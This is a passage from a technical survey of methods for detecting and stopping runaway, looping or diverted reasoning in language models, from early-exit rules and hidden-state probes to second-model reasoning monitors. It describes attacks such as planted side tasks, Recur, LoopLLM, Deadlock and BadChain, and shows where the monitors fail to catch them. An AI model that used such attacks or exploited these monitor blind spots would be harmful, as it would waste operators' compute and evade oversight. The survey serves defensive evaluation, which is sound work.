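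REFRAIN adapts its similarity threshold from question to question, using a bandit algorithm to choose among five values between 0.60 and 0.80. The algorithm favours the values with the best recent rewards but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. The reward is the model's confidence in the final answer minus a penalty for length, so a threshold that often produces confident mistakes can still earn high rewards. Adapting the threshold did help on MATH-500, where the bandit reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for random choice, and used slightly fewer tokens.

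Sun and colleagues tested REFRAIN with Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B on GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA and a set of common-sense questions. It reduced token use by 21% to 54%, and accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +7.1 points. The largest gains, on GPQA, are doubtful. REFRAIN raised Qwen3-8B's GPQA score from 53.5% to 60.1%, but two rewordings of the prompt raised the score with full reasoning to 59.6% and 61.1%. With those prompts, REFRAIN brought no improvement.

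The tests also support using embeddings to detect reworded repetition. On MATH-500, replacing the embeddings with a measure of word overlap left accuracy at 91.2% but increased token use by 19%.

Sun and colleagues give an example in which stopping early lost a correction. When the model reasoned in full on a geometry problem, it started with a wrong angle and later corrected it to 28°, the right answer. REFRAIN stopped the reasoning at 62°. Sun and colleagues suggest that a minimum reasoning length could reduce this risk.

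### A trained predictor of the exit point

*TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to recognise the point where a trace first reaches the model's final answer. To create the training data, another language model read complete traces and marked that point. The final answer need not be correct, so the training requires no answer key.

The classifier is one extra transformer layer that reads the model's internal states. At every token, it predicts whether the answer has appeared. The software ends the reasoning when most of the last ten predictions are positive.

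Nagle and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models and two Ministral models on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They report average reductions in reasoning length of 14% to 55%. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, no competing method produced both shorter reasoning and higher accuracy. That is a good result against other early-exit methods, but accuracy could still be lower than with full reasoning.

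The classifier slows generation by about 11% on Qwen3-8B, but it shortens traces enough that the average response time on MATH-500 problems fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds. It saves less on material unlike its training data. A version trained only on programming saved just 4% of the reasoning tokens on GPQA.

### The cost of asking for trial answers

A count of reasoning tokens alone leaves out the tokens used for trial answers. Hosseini and colleagues counted both for Qwen3-4B and averaged the results over four sets of benchmarks. Think or Not, an entropy-based method, generates several candidate answers after every sentence.

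| Method | Reasoning tokens | Including trial answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 8,344 | 8,344 | 78.4 |
| Answer convergence | 2,051 | 3,191 | 51.1 |
| Think or Not | 6,595 | 11,668 | 69.8 |
| DEER | 6,176 | 6,294 | 77.4 |
| CoDE-Stop | 5,865 | 5,960 | 76.9 |

Think or Not shortened the reasoning by 21% but used 40% more tokens in total than running without early exit. DEER and CoDE-Stop added only about 2% to the reasoning, because they check less often whether the answer is settled.

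The token overhead grows when a check never succeeds. In a runaway of 32,000 tokens with 25-token sentences, checking after every sentence produces 1,280 trial answers. At ten tokens each, they add 12,800 tokens, or 40%. Checking at 90 pauses instead would add only 900 tokens for ten-token answers, but 18,000 if each trial answer were a 200-token program.

Generating trial answers also takes time, but Yang and colleagues found that DEER still reduced response times by 28% to 40%, and by 36% to 59% when it generated the trial answers in parallel with the reasoning.

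### Early exit as a runaway monitor

Early exit can prevent runaways that start after the model has found the answer. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the model solved the problem in its first step, checked the answer by another method, got a different result, and kept checking without ever giving a final answer. With DEER, the model stopped after the first step and gave the correct answer.

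Loops that have already begun are harder to handle. Hosseini and colleagues found that confidence in trial answers tended to rise over time even in incorrect traces. If a loop keeps repeating a wrong result, the model may copy that result into the trial answer with high confidence. DEER would then stop the loop and save tokens but treat the wrong answer as settled.

A loop can also keep the confidence at a level that triggers neither of CoDE-Stop's tests. If the confidence stays at 0.60, it never reaches 0.90, and no pause counts as unstable because 2 × 0.60 − 0.60 is still 0.60. Only instability from before the loop could then end the reasoning, as the weight of that instability slowly grows.

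Some loops, such as an endless string of digits, never trigger a check. DEER and CoDE-Stop check only when a particular word appears, answer convergence only at the end of a sentence, and REFRAIN only at a blank line.

A trace can also get stuck on the right answer. Hosseini and colleagues show a 32,768-token AIME trace that repeats "let me check if there" 239 times while returning to the number 5694. The problem asks for the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1, and then for the sum of two values derived from it. That number is 5694, so the trace already contained what the model needed to answer. A repetition detector would have found the loop much earlier.

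Diversion is a different problem, because a diverted trace may never form an answer to the user's question. REFRAIN can't stop a trace without an earlier answer, and *ConCISE* (2025) describes a confidence detector with the same limitation. DEER prompts the model for an answer, but if the user's question is hard, working on a planted puzzle won't make the model confident in its answer to that question. A rule that waits for a settled answer may then never fire, and the model uses up its token budget on the puzzle.

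The outcome could be better for easy questions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B solved 94.8% of GSM8K problems with its reasoning skipped, almost the same as with full reasoning, but only 26.7% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 70.0% when it reasoned in full. A model might therefore answer the train question confidently even in the middle of a seating puzzle, and DEER would then end the diversion at the first "Wait". But the trial answer might instead be the solution to the puzzle, and since none of these rules compares the answer with the user's question, the model could return the seating plan.

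These predictions are based on the methods' rules. The main experiments for all five methods use ordinary benchmarks, with no planted tasks or encoded questions. TERMINATOR is especially hard to predict because its training set excluded traces in which the labelling model could not find the final answer, so it had little chance to learn what a trace looks like when no answer is coming.

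## Signals inside the model

An operator who runs the model can also read the values it computes while generating each token. Next-token probabilities show the model's uncertainty about the next token. Hidden states are the vectors that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model has 28 layers, and each hidden state has 3,584 numbers. Attention weights set how much each earlier token influences the current one. They add up to 1, so more attention to one part of the text leaves less for the rest.

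### Entropy at the start of a loop

In normal reasoning, the entropy of the next-token probabilities jumps up and down from token to token. Entropy is 1.61 when five tokens each have a probability of 20%, and about 0.008 when one token has 99.9% and another has 0.1%. Duan and colleagues found that entropy collapses towards zero when a loop starts, in both numerical and statement loops.

A monitor could therefore raise an alarm when the most likely token has had a probability above 99% at each of the last 200 steps. This check adds almost no computation, since the model computes the probabilities anyway. It doesn't depend on the length of the repeated passage, and it would probably catch a loop whose repetitions are numbered, because the next number is easy to predict.

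However, the collapse coincides with the repetition, so it gives no early warning. A monitor that checks for low entropy will also miss excessive reflection, which contains many high-entropy tokens such as "But" and "Wait". It may also stop a model that is copying a long number or a block of code from the prompt. *LoopGuard* (2026) reduces this risk by using a run of near-certain tokens as one of three signals in a vote. When the vote indicates a lasting loop, it deletes the repetitive tail from the model's stored record of earlier tokens and lets generation continue, so that later tokens can no longer attend to the deleted text.

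### Telling looping states from normal ones

Duan and colleagues compared the hidden states of the same token, such as a "But" that opens a paragraph, from one round of a loop to the next. In later rounds, the cosine similarity was close to 1, so the internal computation was repeating along with the text. They also trained three types of classifier to tell looping states from normal ones. All three, including a simple linear classifier, were right 99.1% to 99.8% of the time on both models tested.

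These figures are for loops that have already started, which a text comparison could also find. They are also calculated per state rather than per trace, and even a tiny error rate per sentence adds up over a long trace.

A trace starts returning to the same ideas before it repeats text, and this earlier behavior is more useful for early warning. One cluster of states from the 14B model included "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem". Another contained rejected attempts, such as "No valid pairs. Therefore, invalid." Duan and colleagues found that their linear classifier's score rose sharply during this stage, before the first repeated sentence.

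### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

To turn the scores into an alarm, Duan and colleagues use the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, a standard way to detect a change in a stream of measurements. They apply it only to statement loops, because repeated digits can be a legitimate part of a calculation. For each sentence i, the program averages the last layer's hidden states into one vector vᵢ and computes the score

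xᵢ = w · vᵢ + b,

where the weights w and the constant b come from training. A score above 0 suggests a loop. The program then updates a running sum,

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r),

where r is the mean score in non-looping traces. Scores above r raise the sum and scores below r lower it. Because the sum can't fall below 0, a long stretch of healthy reasoning doesn't delay a later alarm. The alarm goes off when S has exceeded a threshold for p sentences in a row.

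The next table shows an invented run with r = −2, a threshold of 6 and p = 3.

| Sentence | Score x | Sum S | Sentences in a row above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 3 | −3.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 3 (alarm) |

The isolated high score at sentence 2 doesn't trigger the alarm, but the run of high scores from sentence 5 onwards does.

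Duan and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, each on at least 50 looping and 50 ordinary traces from LoopBench. The alarm went off before the first repetition in 64% to 76% of looping traces, by an average of 1,306 to 1,872 tokens. It also went off in 24% to 34% of ordinary traces. When the alarm did not require several sentences in a row, it caught 72% to 86% of loops early but flagged 40% to 62% of ordinary traces.

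A monitor that stops a quarter of ordinary traces is unusable on its own, though the paper describes this false positive rate as low. If 1% of traces loop, a monitor with the rates for DeepSeek's distilled 7B model (74% early detection and 24% false positives) would stop about 32 ordinary traces for every loop it caught early.

The false positive rate is also much higher than the calibration should allow. Duan and colleagues set each threshold at 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest sum in a held-out set of 50 normal traces per model. If new normal traces resemble those 50, the chance that one exceeds even their highest sum is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Either the test traces differed from the calibration traces, or the calibration didn't work as described.

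A difference in length could be part of the explanation. When r equals the normal mean, the sum does not drift downwards during ordinary reasoning, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of sentences. If the scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the sum averages about 8 after 100 sentences and 16 after 400. A long ordinary trace is therefore more likely to set off a false alarm than a short one. Textbook versions of CUSUM set r between the normal mean and the looping mean, which would make the sum drift downwards during ordinary reasoning.

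The lead time needs similar caution because it averages only the successful early alarms, and a chance alarm near the start of a trace counts as a very early warning. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) points out that neither this work nor the later studies described below tested token-by-token alarms against an annotated onset with a fixed limit on false alarms. Researchers who predict epileptic seizures report both the detection rate and the false alarm rate for a stated warning period. A similar test for loops might count only alarms in the 2,000 tokens before the onset and cap the false positive rate at 1%.

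### Checking at paragraph breaks

In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) read only one hidden state per paragraph, the last layer's state at the blank line that ends it. They call paragraphs "word salad" if they repeat earlier ones exactly or with slight variations.

To train the classifier, the researchers collected 1,000 traces from each model. They labelled a paragraph as word salad if its embedding had a similarity of at least 0.99 to one of the previous 100 paragraphs. Once several consecutive paragraphs had received this label, they labelled everything from that point on as word salad. They then trained a linear classifier to predict these labels from the hidden states. The classifier approximates a text-based repetition test without running an encoder on every paragraph.

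The program cuts the trace after two flagged paragraphs in a row, or five if they are shorter than ten tokens. It then inserts a sentence about focusing on the core problem and gives the model another 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. The table shows the results for DeepSeek's distilled 7B model.

| Test | Temperature | Classifier accuracy (%) | Tokens saved (%) | Change in task accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
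| GSM8K | 0 | 92.7 | 25 | +0.5 |
| MATH-500 | 0 | 92.3 | 31 | −0.8 |
| GPQA | 0 | 93.5 | 54 | −2.5 |
| GSM8K | 0.6 | 91.4 | 3 | +0.2 |
| MATH-500 | 0.6 | 88.1 | 11 | −0.4 |
| GPQA | 0.6 | 93.8 | 14 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.6 | 78.0 | 20 | −1.7 |

Across the three models tested, the method saved 25% to 57% of tokens at temperature 0 but at most 27% at 0.6. The results at 0.6 are more relevant to normal use. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* notes that DeepSeek suggests a temperature of about 0.6 and advises against always picking the most probable token, as happens at temperature 0.

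At temperature 0.6, the model often stops repeating itself without intervention. On AIME, only 14% of the 7B model's paragraphs after the cutting point were word salad, compared with 82% at temperature 0. A cut at 0.6 therefore removes mostly new text, some of which may be useful. The measured loss of 1.7 points is small, equal to about four of 240 attempts.

The classifier detects repetition after it has built up, so it gives little advance warning. In one trace, the model added 6,270 and 3,737 in two ways and got 10,007 and 9,997. Paragraph 209, which restated the wrong total, scored almost exactly 0. Similar paragraphs scored 0.00004 at paragraph 255 and 1.000 at paragraph 430. Xie and colleagues describe the models as "self-aware" when trapped, but their results show only that a classifier can separate the two kinds of hidden state.

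The classifier takes about 5 milliseconds per prediction, while the 7B model needs 39 milliseconds per token. With 32 tokens per paragraph, waiting for each prediction would slow generation by about 0.4%, and running the classifier in parallel should avoid even that delay. This overhead is estimated rather than measured in a complete system. The method may work less well on other models. A classifier for Qwen3-8B was right for 78% to 88% of paragraphs, and some traces started looping again after the cut.

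### Predicting a runaway from the first 50 tokens

A much earlier warning would save more computation. *Token Budget Saturation* tested whether hidden states near the start of a trace can be used to predict that the model will never finish. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model attempted 200 AIME problems with a limit of 10,000 tokens and finished its reasoning on 62% of them. The researchers trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read hidden states) to predict which problems it would finish.

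They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen runaway gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen ordinary trace. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. At token 50, the probe reached 0.615, compared with 0.541 for a classifier that used token entropy, repetition and length. At token 150, the best of the 28 layers reached 0.608.

A probe with an AUC of 0.61 catches only about one runaway in ten at a false positive rate of 5%, assuming the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread. Its advantage over the simpler classifier is also uncertain (p = 0.063 across all nine positions tested).

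The calculation also inflates the probe's AUC, because the researchers replaced every value below 0.5 with 1 minus that value. If they did this separately for each of the five test groups of about 40 traces, a probe with no information would average about 0.58.

The problem number would have predicted runaways better than the probe did. AIME problems are numbered 1 to 15 and tend to get harder. In an earlier run on the same 200 problems, problems 11 to 15 accounted for 41 of the 87 runaways but only 18 of the 113 traces that finished. Flagging those five numbers gives an AUC of 0.66. The probe may therefore have picked up only part of the information about difficulty already in the question.

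Hidden states can be more informative about a related outcome, whether the reasoning will succeed. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), states from the first reasoning step of a 7B DeepSeek-R1 model predicted success with an AUC of 0.686. That is too weak for a stopping rule, and a model can give a wrong answer without runaway generation. *Token Budget Saturation* acknowledges that its probe is not accurate enough for production use.

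### Where the attention goes

RADAR, a monitor by Zhang and colleagues, uses attention to classify a trace into one of four states. The labels for its training data come from complete traces and turn the distinction between useful and excessive reflection into a count:

- direct answering has no reconsideration of earlier conclusions;
- effective (useful) reflection has one to five episodes of reconsideration;
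- excessive reflection has more than five episodes;
- persistent looping reaches the token limit, and its most common short phrase takes up at least twice the usual share of the text.

Zhang and colleagues describe their first measure, "prompt attention share", as the share of attention on the prompt. However, the published formula adds up the weights from the last prompt token to the current position, so it measures attention to the generated text plus one prompt token. Since the weights add up to 1, attention to the prompt is almost exactly the remainder, and a classifier could learn from either quantity. But by the formula, a rising value means that the model is attending more to its own output.

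The second measure, cross-context token similarity, takes the words that occur in both the prompt and the generated text and compares how attention is distributed among them in each. Suppose "train" and "hours" are the only shared words. If they receive 60% and 40% of the attention within the prompt, but 90% and 10% within the generated text, the similarity is 1 − ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.7. In DeepSeek's distilled 14B model, the similarity averaged 0.81 for direct answering, 0.71 for effective reflection, 0.12 for excessive reflection and 0.39 for looping. The gap between looping and effective reflection was much smaller in GLM-4.7-Flash, where they averaged 0.75 and 0.81.

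The classifier combines the trend of the first measure, the level of the second and the logarithm of the number of tokens generated. At runtime, it checks the trace when the total length reaches 256 tokens and each time the length doubles after that. A trace that goes wrong just after 4,096 tokens is therefore not checked again until it reaches 8,192.

Across five models, RADAR assigned the correct state to 89.8% of traces on average (Zhang and colleagues report this as micro-F1, which equals accuracy here). It did worse on attacks that failed to cause a loop, where the correct state was one of the two ordinary ones. When an attack called Recur failed, RADAR was right 18% of the time on the 14B model and never on QwQ-32B or Qwen3.6-27B.

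Zhang and colleagues argue that such traces can contain excessive reflection even if they end normally. In one example, GLM-4.7-Flash produced the correct weight of a bag of sweets, kept generating doubts about the numbers, and stopped by itself after 2,583 tokens. Another possibility is that the classifier partly detects the attack prompt instead of a fault in the reasoning.

The next table shows the average token position at which RADAR's combined confidence in excessive reflection or looping reached different levels. Recur provokes endless reconsideration, LoopLLM provokes repetition, and missing-premise questions leave out information needed for an answer.

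| Cause | Loop begins | 50% confidence | 70% confidence | 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recur | 994 | 75 | 267 | 1,911 |
| LoopLLM | 2,141 | 997 | 1,269 | 2,461 |
| Missing premise | 4,447 | 450 | 735 | 1,599 |

For missing-premise questions, an alarm at 50% confidence would come about 4,000 tokens before the loop. Waiting for 90% would lose the early warning for the other two causes. But the table covers only successful attacks, so it doesn't show how many ordinary traces cross the same levels. At the final checkpoint of each trace, the 50% threshold separated ordinary from runaway traces with 75% to 91% accuracy, depending on the model. A monitor could also stop an ordinary trace that crossed the threshold earlier but would have recovered.

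### Correcting attention instead of stopping

When RADAR's confidence that a trace shows excessive reflection or looping exceeds 50%, Zhang and colleagues' program lets the reasoning continue but rescales the attention weights in selected layers towards the pattern seen in normal traces. On average across the five models, this reduced the share of attacked runs that looped from 37.0% to 27.2%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 67.5% to 71.5%.

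The gain in accuracy may be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with a test of 125 questions per model. With that many questions, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 6 points. The largest gain, on Qwen3.6-27B, was 10.4 points.

Zhang and colleagues compared other methods on DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B, where 56% of attacked runs looped without a defence. The attention correction reduced looping to 40.0% but also lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks from 66.4% to 65.6%. AUSteer, which adjusts the model's internal activations, reduced looping to 37.3% with no loss of accuracy. Blocking any repeat of a three-token sequence removed all the loops but lowered accuracy by 8 points.

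### Whether early warning is worth the cost

These monitors need access to the model's internals and separate training for each model, because classifiers don't transfer between models. The three models Xie and colleagues tested have hidden states of 1,536, 3,584 and 4,096 numbers, and even for vectors of equal length, a given position can mean different things in different models. An operator would need to collect new traces and at least recheck the classifier after each model update. Collecting enough traces is hardest for models that rarely run away. Duan and colleagues had to leave out of their CUSUM tests any model with fewer than 50 looping traces.

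Some signals take more computation to read than others. A linear classifier on hidden states needs a few thousand multiplications, which is negligible beside the billions of operations the model performs per token. Attention weights take more computation to read because fast implementations avoid storing them. In a model with 32 layers and 32 sets of weights per layer, a token at position 16,000 has about 16 million attention weights. Zhang and colleagues reduce the work by sampling their two measures every 32 tokens.

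For verbatim loops, an early alarm saves only slightly more tokens than a text detector. Suppose a loop starts at token 6,000 and the budget is 32,000. A text detector that needs 500 tokens of repetition stops at 6,500 and saves 25,500 tokens. A CUSUM alarm 1,500 tokens before the loop saves 27,500, or 8% more, but at the published false-alarm rates it would also stop a quarter to a third of ordinary traces. Acting earlier may still help the model recover. When Duan and colleagues inserted a request to conclude after an early alarm, their 7B model ended its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 88% of cases, compared with 80% when they inserted it after three repetitions.

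Internal signals could be more useful for detecting excessive reflection that never turns into repeated text, since text detectors are weakest there. Of these monitors, only RADAR has a separate class for it, and the training examples for that class all come from one attack. None of the tests included a planted side task, so it is unknown whether any of these signals would detect diversion.

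## A second language model that reads the trace

A second language model can read the trace and judge whether a step of reasoning is sound, which none of the signals described so far can do. It needs no access to the first model's internals and no further training. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such monitor, the Reasoning Safety Monitor. It mainly checks reasoning, and runaway generation is only one of the faults it looks for.

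### From blank line to verdict

The monitor runs alongside the reasoning model and receives the text as the model generates it. Whenever a blank line arrives, the monitor treats everything since the previous blank line as one step. It then sends the second model a fixed set of instructions, the user's problem, any background material, all the earlier steps and the new step.

The second model replies in a fixed format. It states whether the new step contains an error, names the type of error, gives its confidence from 0 to 1, quotes the faulty text and explains the fault in at most 50 words. The instructions list nine types of error in three groups:

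- misreading the problem: misinterpretation, a missing constraint, or a wrong translation into symbols;
- faulty execution: a logical fallacy, a calculation error, or an inconsistency with another step;
- faulty management of the reasoning: a loop, a deviation from the goal, or a premature conclusion.

Any error stops generation, regardless of its type and even if the stated confidence is low. For example, if the second paragraph of the train trace were "That makes 3 hours 30 minutes," the verdict would be a calculation error and the run would end there.

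Two further instructions are meant to prevent false alarms. The second model must judge only the newest step, and it must not flag speculation, hypotheses or questions unless they are stated as definite conclusions. It would therefore not flag "Maybe it takes 3 hours 30 minutes". This rule allows exploratory reasoning, but it may also allow excessive reflection, which consists largely of such sentences. To stop the trace that repeatedly raises doubts about time zones, the second model would have to classify it as a loop even though each new doubt is acceptable by itself.

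### Finding the first error

To check that all nine types occur in practice, Wang and colleagues had people annotate 4,155 reasoning chains. Of these, 1,044 were mathematics solutions produced without an attack, and the rest came from four attacks. Only 440 came from the two attacks that cause runaways: the side-task attack of Kumar and colleagues, and Deadlock, which uses crafted token embeddings to keep a model in a loop.

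Loops and other management errors made up at most 1.7% of the errors in the harder set of unattacked solutions. Wang and colleagues conclude that such errors strongly indicate manipulation. Their conclusion doesn't hold for reasoning models in general, because Twist and colleagues found these models looping on ordinary programming tasks.

The main test uses 450 faulty chains, apparently 50 for each error type. A monitor succeeds on a chain if it identifies the exact step where the first error occurs. The table shows the success rates of Gemini-3-Flash with two prompts. One lists the nine error types, and with the other the model is asked only whether the step contains an error.

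| Error type | Types not named (%) | Types named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | 92 | 94 |
| Missing constraint | 40 | 42 |
| Wrong symbols | 78 | 76 |
| Logical fallacy | 96 | 100 |
| Calculation error | 92 | 92 |
| Inconsistency | 94 | 96 |
| Loop | 2 | 94 |
| Goal deviation | 30 | 98 |
| Premature conclusion | 44 | 92 |
| All types | 63.11 | 87.11 |

Naming the types in the prompt made almost no difference for ordinary mistakes but helped a great deal with loops and deviations. The shorter prompt covers logical correctness, and a true sentence is still correct when it is repeated 50 times. Only Gemini-3-Flash improved this much. Loop localisation rose only from 90% to 98% with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, and from 60% to 62% with GPT-4o. Missing constraints stayed hard for every model, probably because an omission leaves no false sentence to identify.

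Overall, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B each located 83.56% of the errors. GPT-4o located 68.67%, about the same as a process reward model (68%). A simple fact-checking prompt located just 36.22% overall but scored 98% on loops. It also flagged 84% of sound chains, so it may have scored well on loops only because it flags almost everything and many of these loops start early.

Monitors are much less reliable at finding the first error in harder material. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as monitors on 237 physics solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the models found the exact first false step in 19.6% of faulty solutions when they read one step at a time, as a live monitor must, and in 26.1% when they could see the whole solution. The task is hard for experts too. When physicists and a debate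 between two AI models each named a first false step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time.

### Tokens saved under attack

Wang and colleagues also ran the monitor live on 100 common-sense questions, with GPT-4o as the second model. The next table shows the average amplification.

| Reasoning model | Attack | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Side task | 3.39 | 0.67 |
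| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Deadlock | 33.86 | 0.11 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Side task | 29.74 | 0.26 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Deadlock | 16.85 | 4.69 |

An amplification below 1 means that the run ended before a normal answer would have been complete. At 0.11, a question that normally takes 1,000 tokens stops after 110, which leaves the user with a fragment of reasoning. The figure therefore measures the tokens saved, not whether the user got an answer. A monitor that cancelled every request after its first step would score as well or better.

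The same problem affects the tests with attacks that aim at a wrong answer. The success rate of one such attack, BadChain, fell to zero from 78% on one model and 73% on another. But cancelling a run also prevents a wrong answer, so these results don't show how many users received a correct one.

The worst result, 4.69, is an average of per-question ratios, so it could combine two very different outcomes. The average would be about the same if the monitor had stopped 73% of the runs at a ratio of 0.1 and missed the other 27% completely.

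### Errors that the model would have corrected

The published false positive rate is 1.04%, or 2 of 193 chains. With so few chains, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 3.7%. The published rate is for Gemini-3-Flash, but the live tests used GPT-4o, and Wang and colleagues give no rate for that model.

A bigger limitation is that all 193 chains were error-free mathematics solutions. Reasoning models often make a mistake and then correct it. After "That makes 3 hours 30 minutes", the train trace might have continued with "Check: 14:50 plus 3:30 is 18:20, so it must be 2 hours 30 minutes." The monitor would have correctly flagged the first step as wrong, but it would have ended the run before the correction, and the user would not have received the correct answer.

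Such corrections are common in reasoning models. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, counted traces in which a model made a visible error, noticed it and went on to the right answer. Each of four reasoning models produced between 471 and 576 such traces, while each of six models without reasoning training produced between 8 and 35. If each reasoning model made 4,800 attempts, as the other models did, it corrected itself this way in 10% to 12% of them.

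Results are similar when errors are inserted deliberately. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-4B explicitly recovered from 42.7% of the errors inserted into school word problems and 81.9% of those inserted into competition problems. DeepSeek's R1 models rarely corrected the errors in the word problems, but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases.

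Even polished solutions can contain harmless errors. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics test, 24 of the 154 solutions with a correct answer included a false step. One included the false claim that a certain matrix had rank one. A calculation several steps later gave the rank as *d*, and the solution then reached the correct bound.

Other automatic checkers also have trouble with corrected errors. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested three process reward models on solutions with correct final answers. The models were right 98%, 93% and 79% of the time on solutions without errors, and 88%, 59% and 27% of the time on solutions that contained an error and its correction. The researchers then trained a scorer to use a different rule, which counts a step after an error as wrong if it builds on the error and as correct if it repairs the error or starts a sound new approach.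 A runtime monitor could use this rule to hold back its alarm until later steps have built on the mistake. That would lengthen the detection delay, and Wang and colleagues did not try it.

Stopping generation at an error sometimes prevents useless work. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) classified 89% of 484 errors by four models as traps, in which the model keeps building on an early mistake. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports a 40% drop in accuracy when the first step is wrong. But the monitor has to decide whether to stop generation when the error appears, before anyone can know whether the model will correct it.

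An operator could let ordinary mistakes pass by stopping only for loops and goal deviation. But this rule would miss most diversions at their first faulty step if the second model labelled errors as the annotators did. They labelled 74.5% of the errors under the side-task attack as misinterpretation and only 25% as goal deviation.

False alarms also accumulate over a long trace. If the 193 sound chains had eight steps each, a false-alarm rate of 1.04% per chain would mean about 0.13% per step. At that rate, the monitor would stop 23% of sound traces with 200 steps. In the physics test, monitors reading step by step flagged between 3% (Claude Fable 5) and 82% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) of sound solutions.

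### Blank lines or fixed-size chunks

In one example from Wang and colleagues, their monitor increased the total time of an attack from 41.92 seconds to 50.06. Phi-4-mini-reasoning fell into a loop whose text contained no blank lines, so the monitor detected no end to the step and received the whole loop as one huge step after generation had finished. The second model recognised the loop but started to quote it in full, and reached its own output limit before writing the explanation.

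Blank lines can also come too often. Paragraphs in Xie and colleagues' tests averaged about 32 tokens, so checking a 32,000-token trace at every blank line would take about 1,000 calls to the second model. Yang and colleagues add that splitting at blank lines can break up a thought. Even smaller units don't help a language model judge the reasoning. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes an attempt to check traces line by line, which was unreliable because one logical step often spanned several lines and one line sometimes contained several steps.

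Fixed-size chunks, such as the 64-word chunks that Aziz and Kibria use, prevent text without blank lines from delaying the check. Such chunks work well for embeddings, which only need to capture the general content. Splitting an equation is more harmful when a language model judges correctness, because half an equation can look like an error.

A combined rule would end a step at the first blank line after 100 tokens, or at 300 tokens if none appears by then. The minimum merges very short paragraphs, and the maximum limits how much of a loop the monitor can receive at once. The limit should count tokens instead of words, so it also applies to long strings of digits. Wang and colleagues suggested token-bounded chunks as a remedy but did not test them.

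### The cost of rereading

Each call includes all the earlier steps, so the calls keep getting longer. Let the trace have n steps of s tokens each, and let the instructions and the problem take P tokens. Call number k then contains P + ks tokens, and all n calls together contain

nP + s(1 + 2 + … + n) = nP + sn(n + 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. With 1,000 steps of 32 tokens and P = 800, the total is 800,000 + 16,016,000, or about 16.8 million tokens, which is 525 times the length of the trace. Steps of 200 tokens would reduce the total to 2.7 million. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million input tokens, checking the trace in 32-token steps would cost $1.68, while generating it costs $0.80 at the price given earlier for Claude Opus 4.7.

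Caching removes most of the repeated computation. An inference engine can keep its results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them if the next prompt starts with the same text. The published prompt suits this because the instructions come first and the newest step comes last. The engine then processes each step only once, about 33,000 tokens in all. Some providers still charge a reduced price for cached tokens, so their bills still grow quadratically.

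Caching doesn't reduce the second model's output. Even a verdict of "no error" takes perhaps 40 tokens in the required format, so 1,000 verdicts add 40,000 tokens, more than the trace itself. If the second model reasons before each verdict, it generates even more tokens and needs its own token limit.

The small encoder of Aziz and Kibria reads each chunk once, for a total of 32,000 tokens over the whole trace. If the second model uses 100 times as much computation per token, then without caching it would need about 50,000 times as much computation as the encoder, and with caching about 230 times as much. The computation for comparing embeddings also grows quadratically, but comparing all pairs of 376 chunks takes only about 27 million multiplications.

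Measurements on a simpler kind of monitor fit the same pattern. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) compared two ways of searching streamed text for forbidden patterns. Rescanning all the text with every new chunk took time almost exactly proportional to the square of the text's length, while incremental scanning took time proportional to the length. At 16,384 characters, however, the incremental scanner without its cache took 216 milliseconds and the rescanning one took 97, so the method that scales better can still be slower on short texts.

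The monitor works in parallel, so users may notice little delay. In the BadChain test on DeepSeek-V3.2, total time was only 4% above normal, and stopping a Deadlock run cut its time from 428 seconds to less than 4. Wang and colleagues measured time only under attack, but an operator also pays to run the monitor on every ordinary request.

A long history can also make the verdicts worse. When the quantum field theory researchers gave a strong language model complete traces and the correct solutions, the method failed on traces above 10,000 tokens, and the model often attributed errors to approaches already abandoned in the trace. *ReasoningLens* (2026), a tool for diagnosing reasoning errors, instead reads the trace in portions and keeps a summary of the earlier ones. This limits the length of each call, but the summary may omit a detail that a later step contradicts.

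### Smaller models trained for the job

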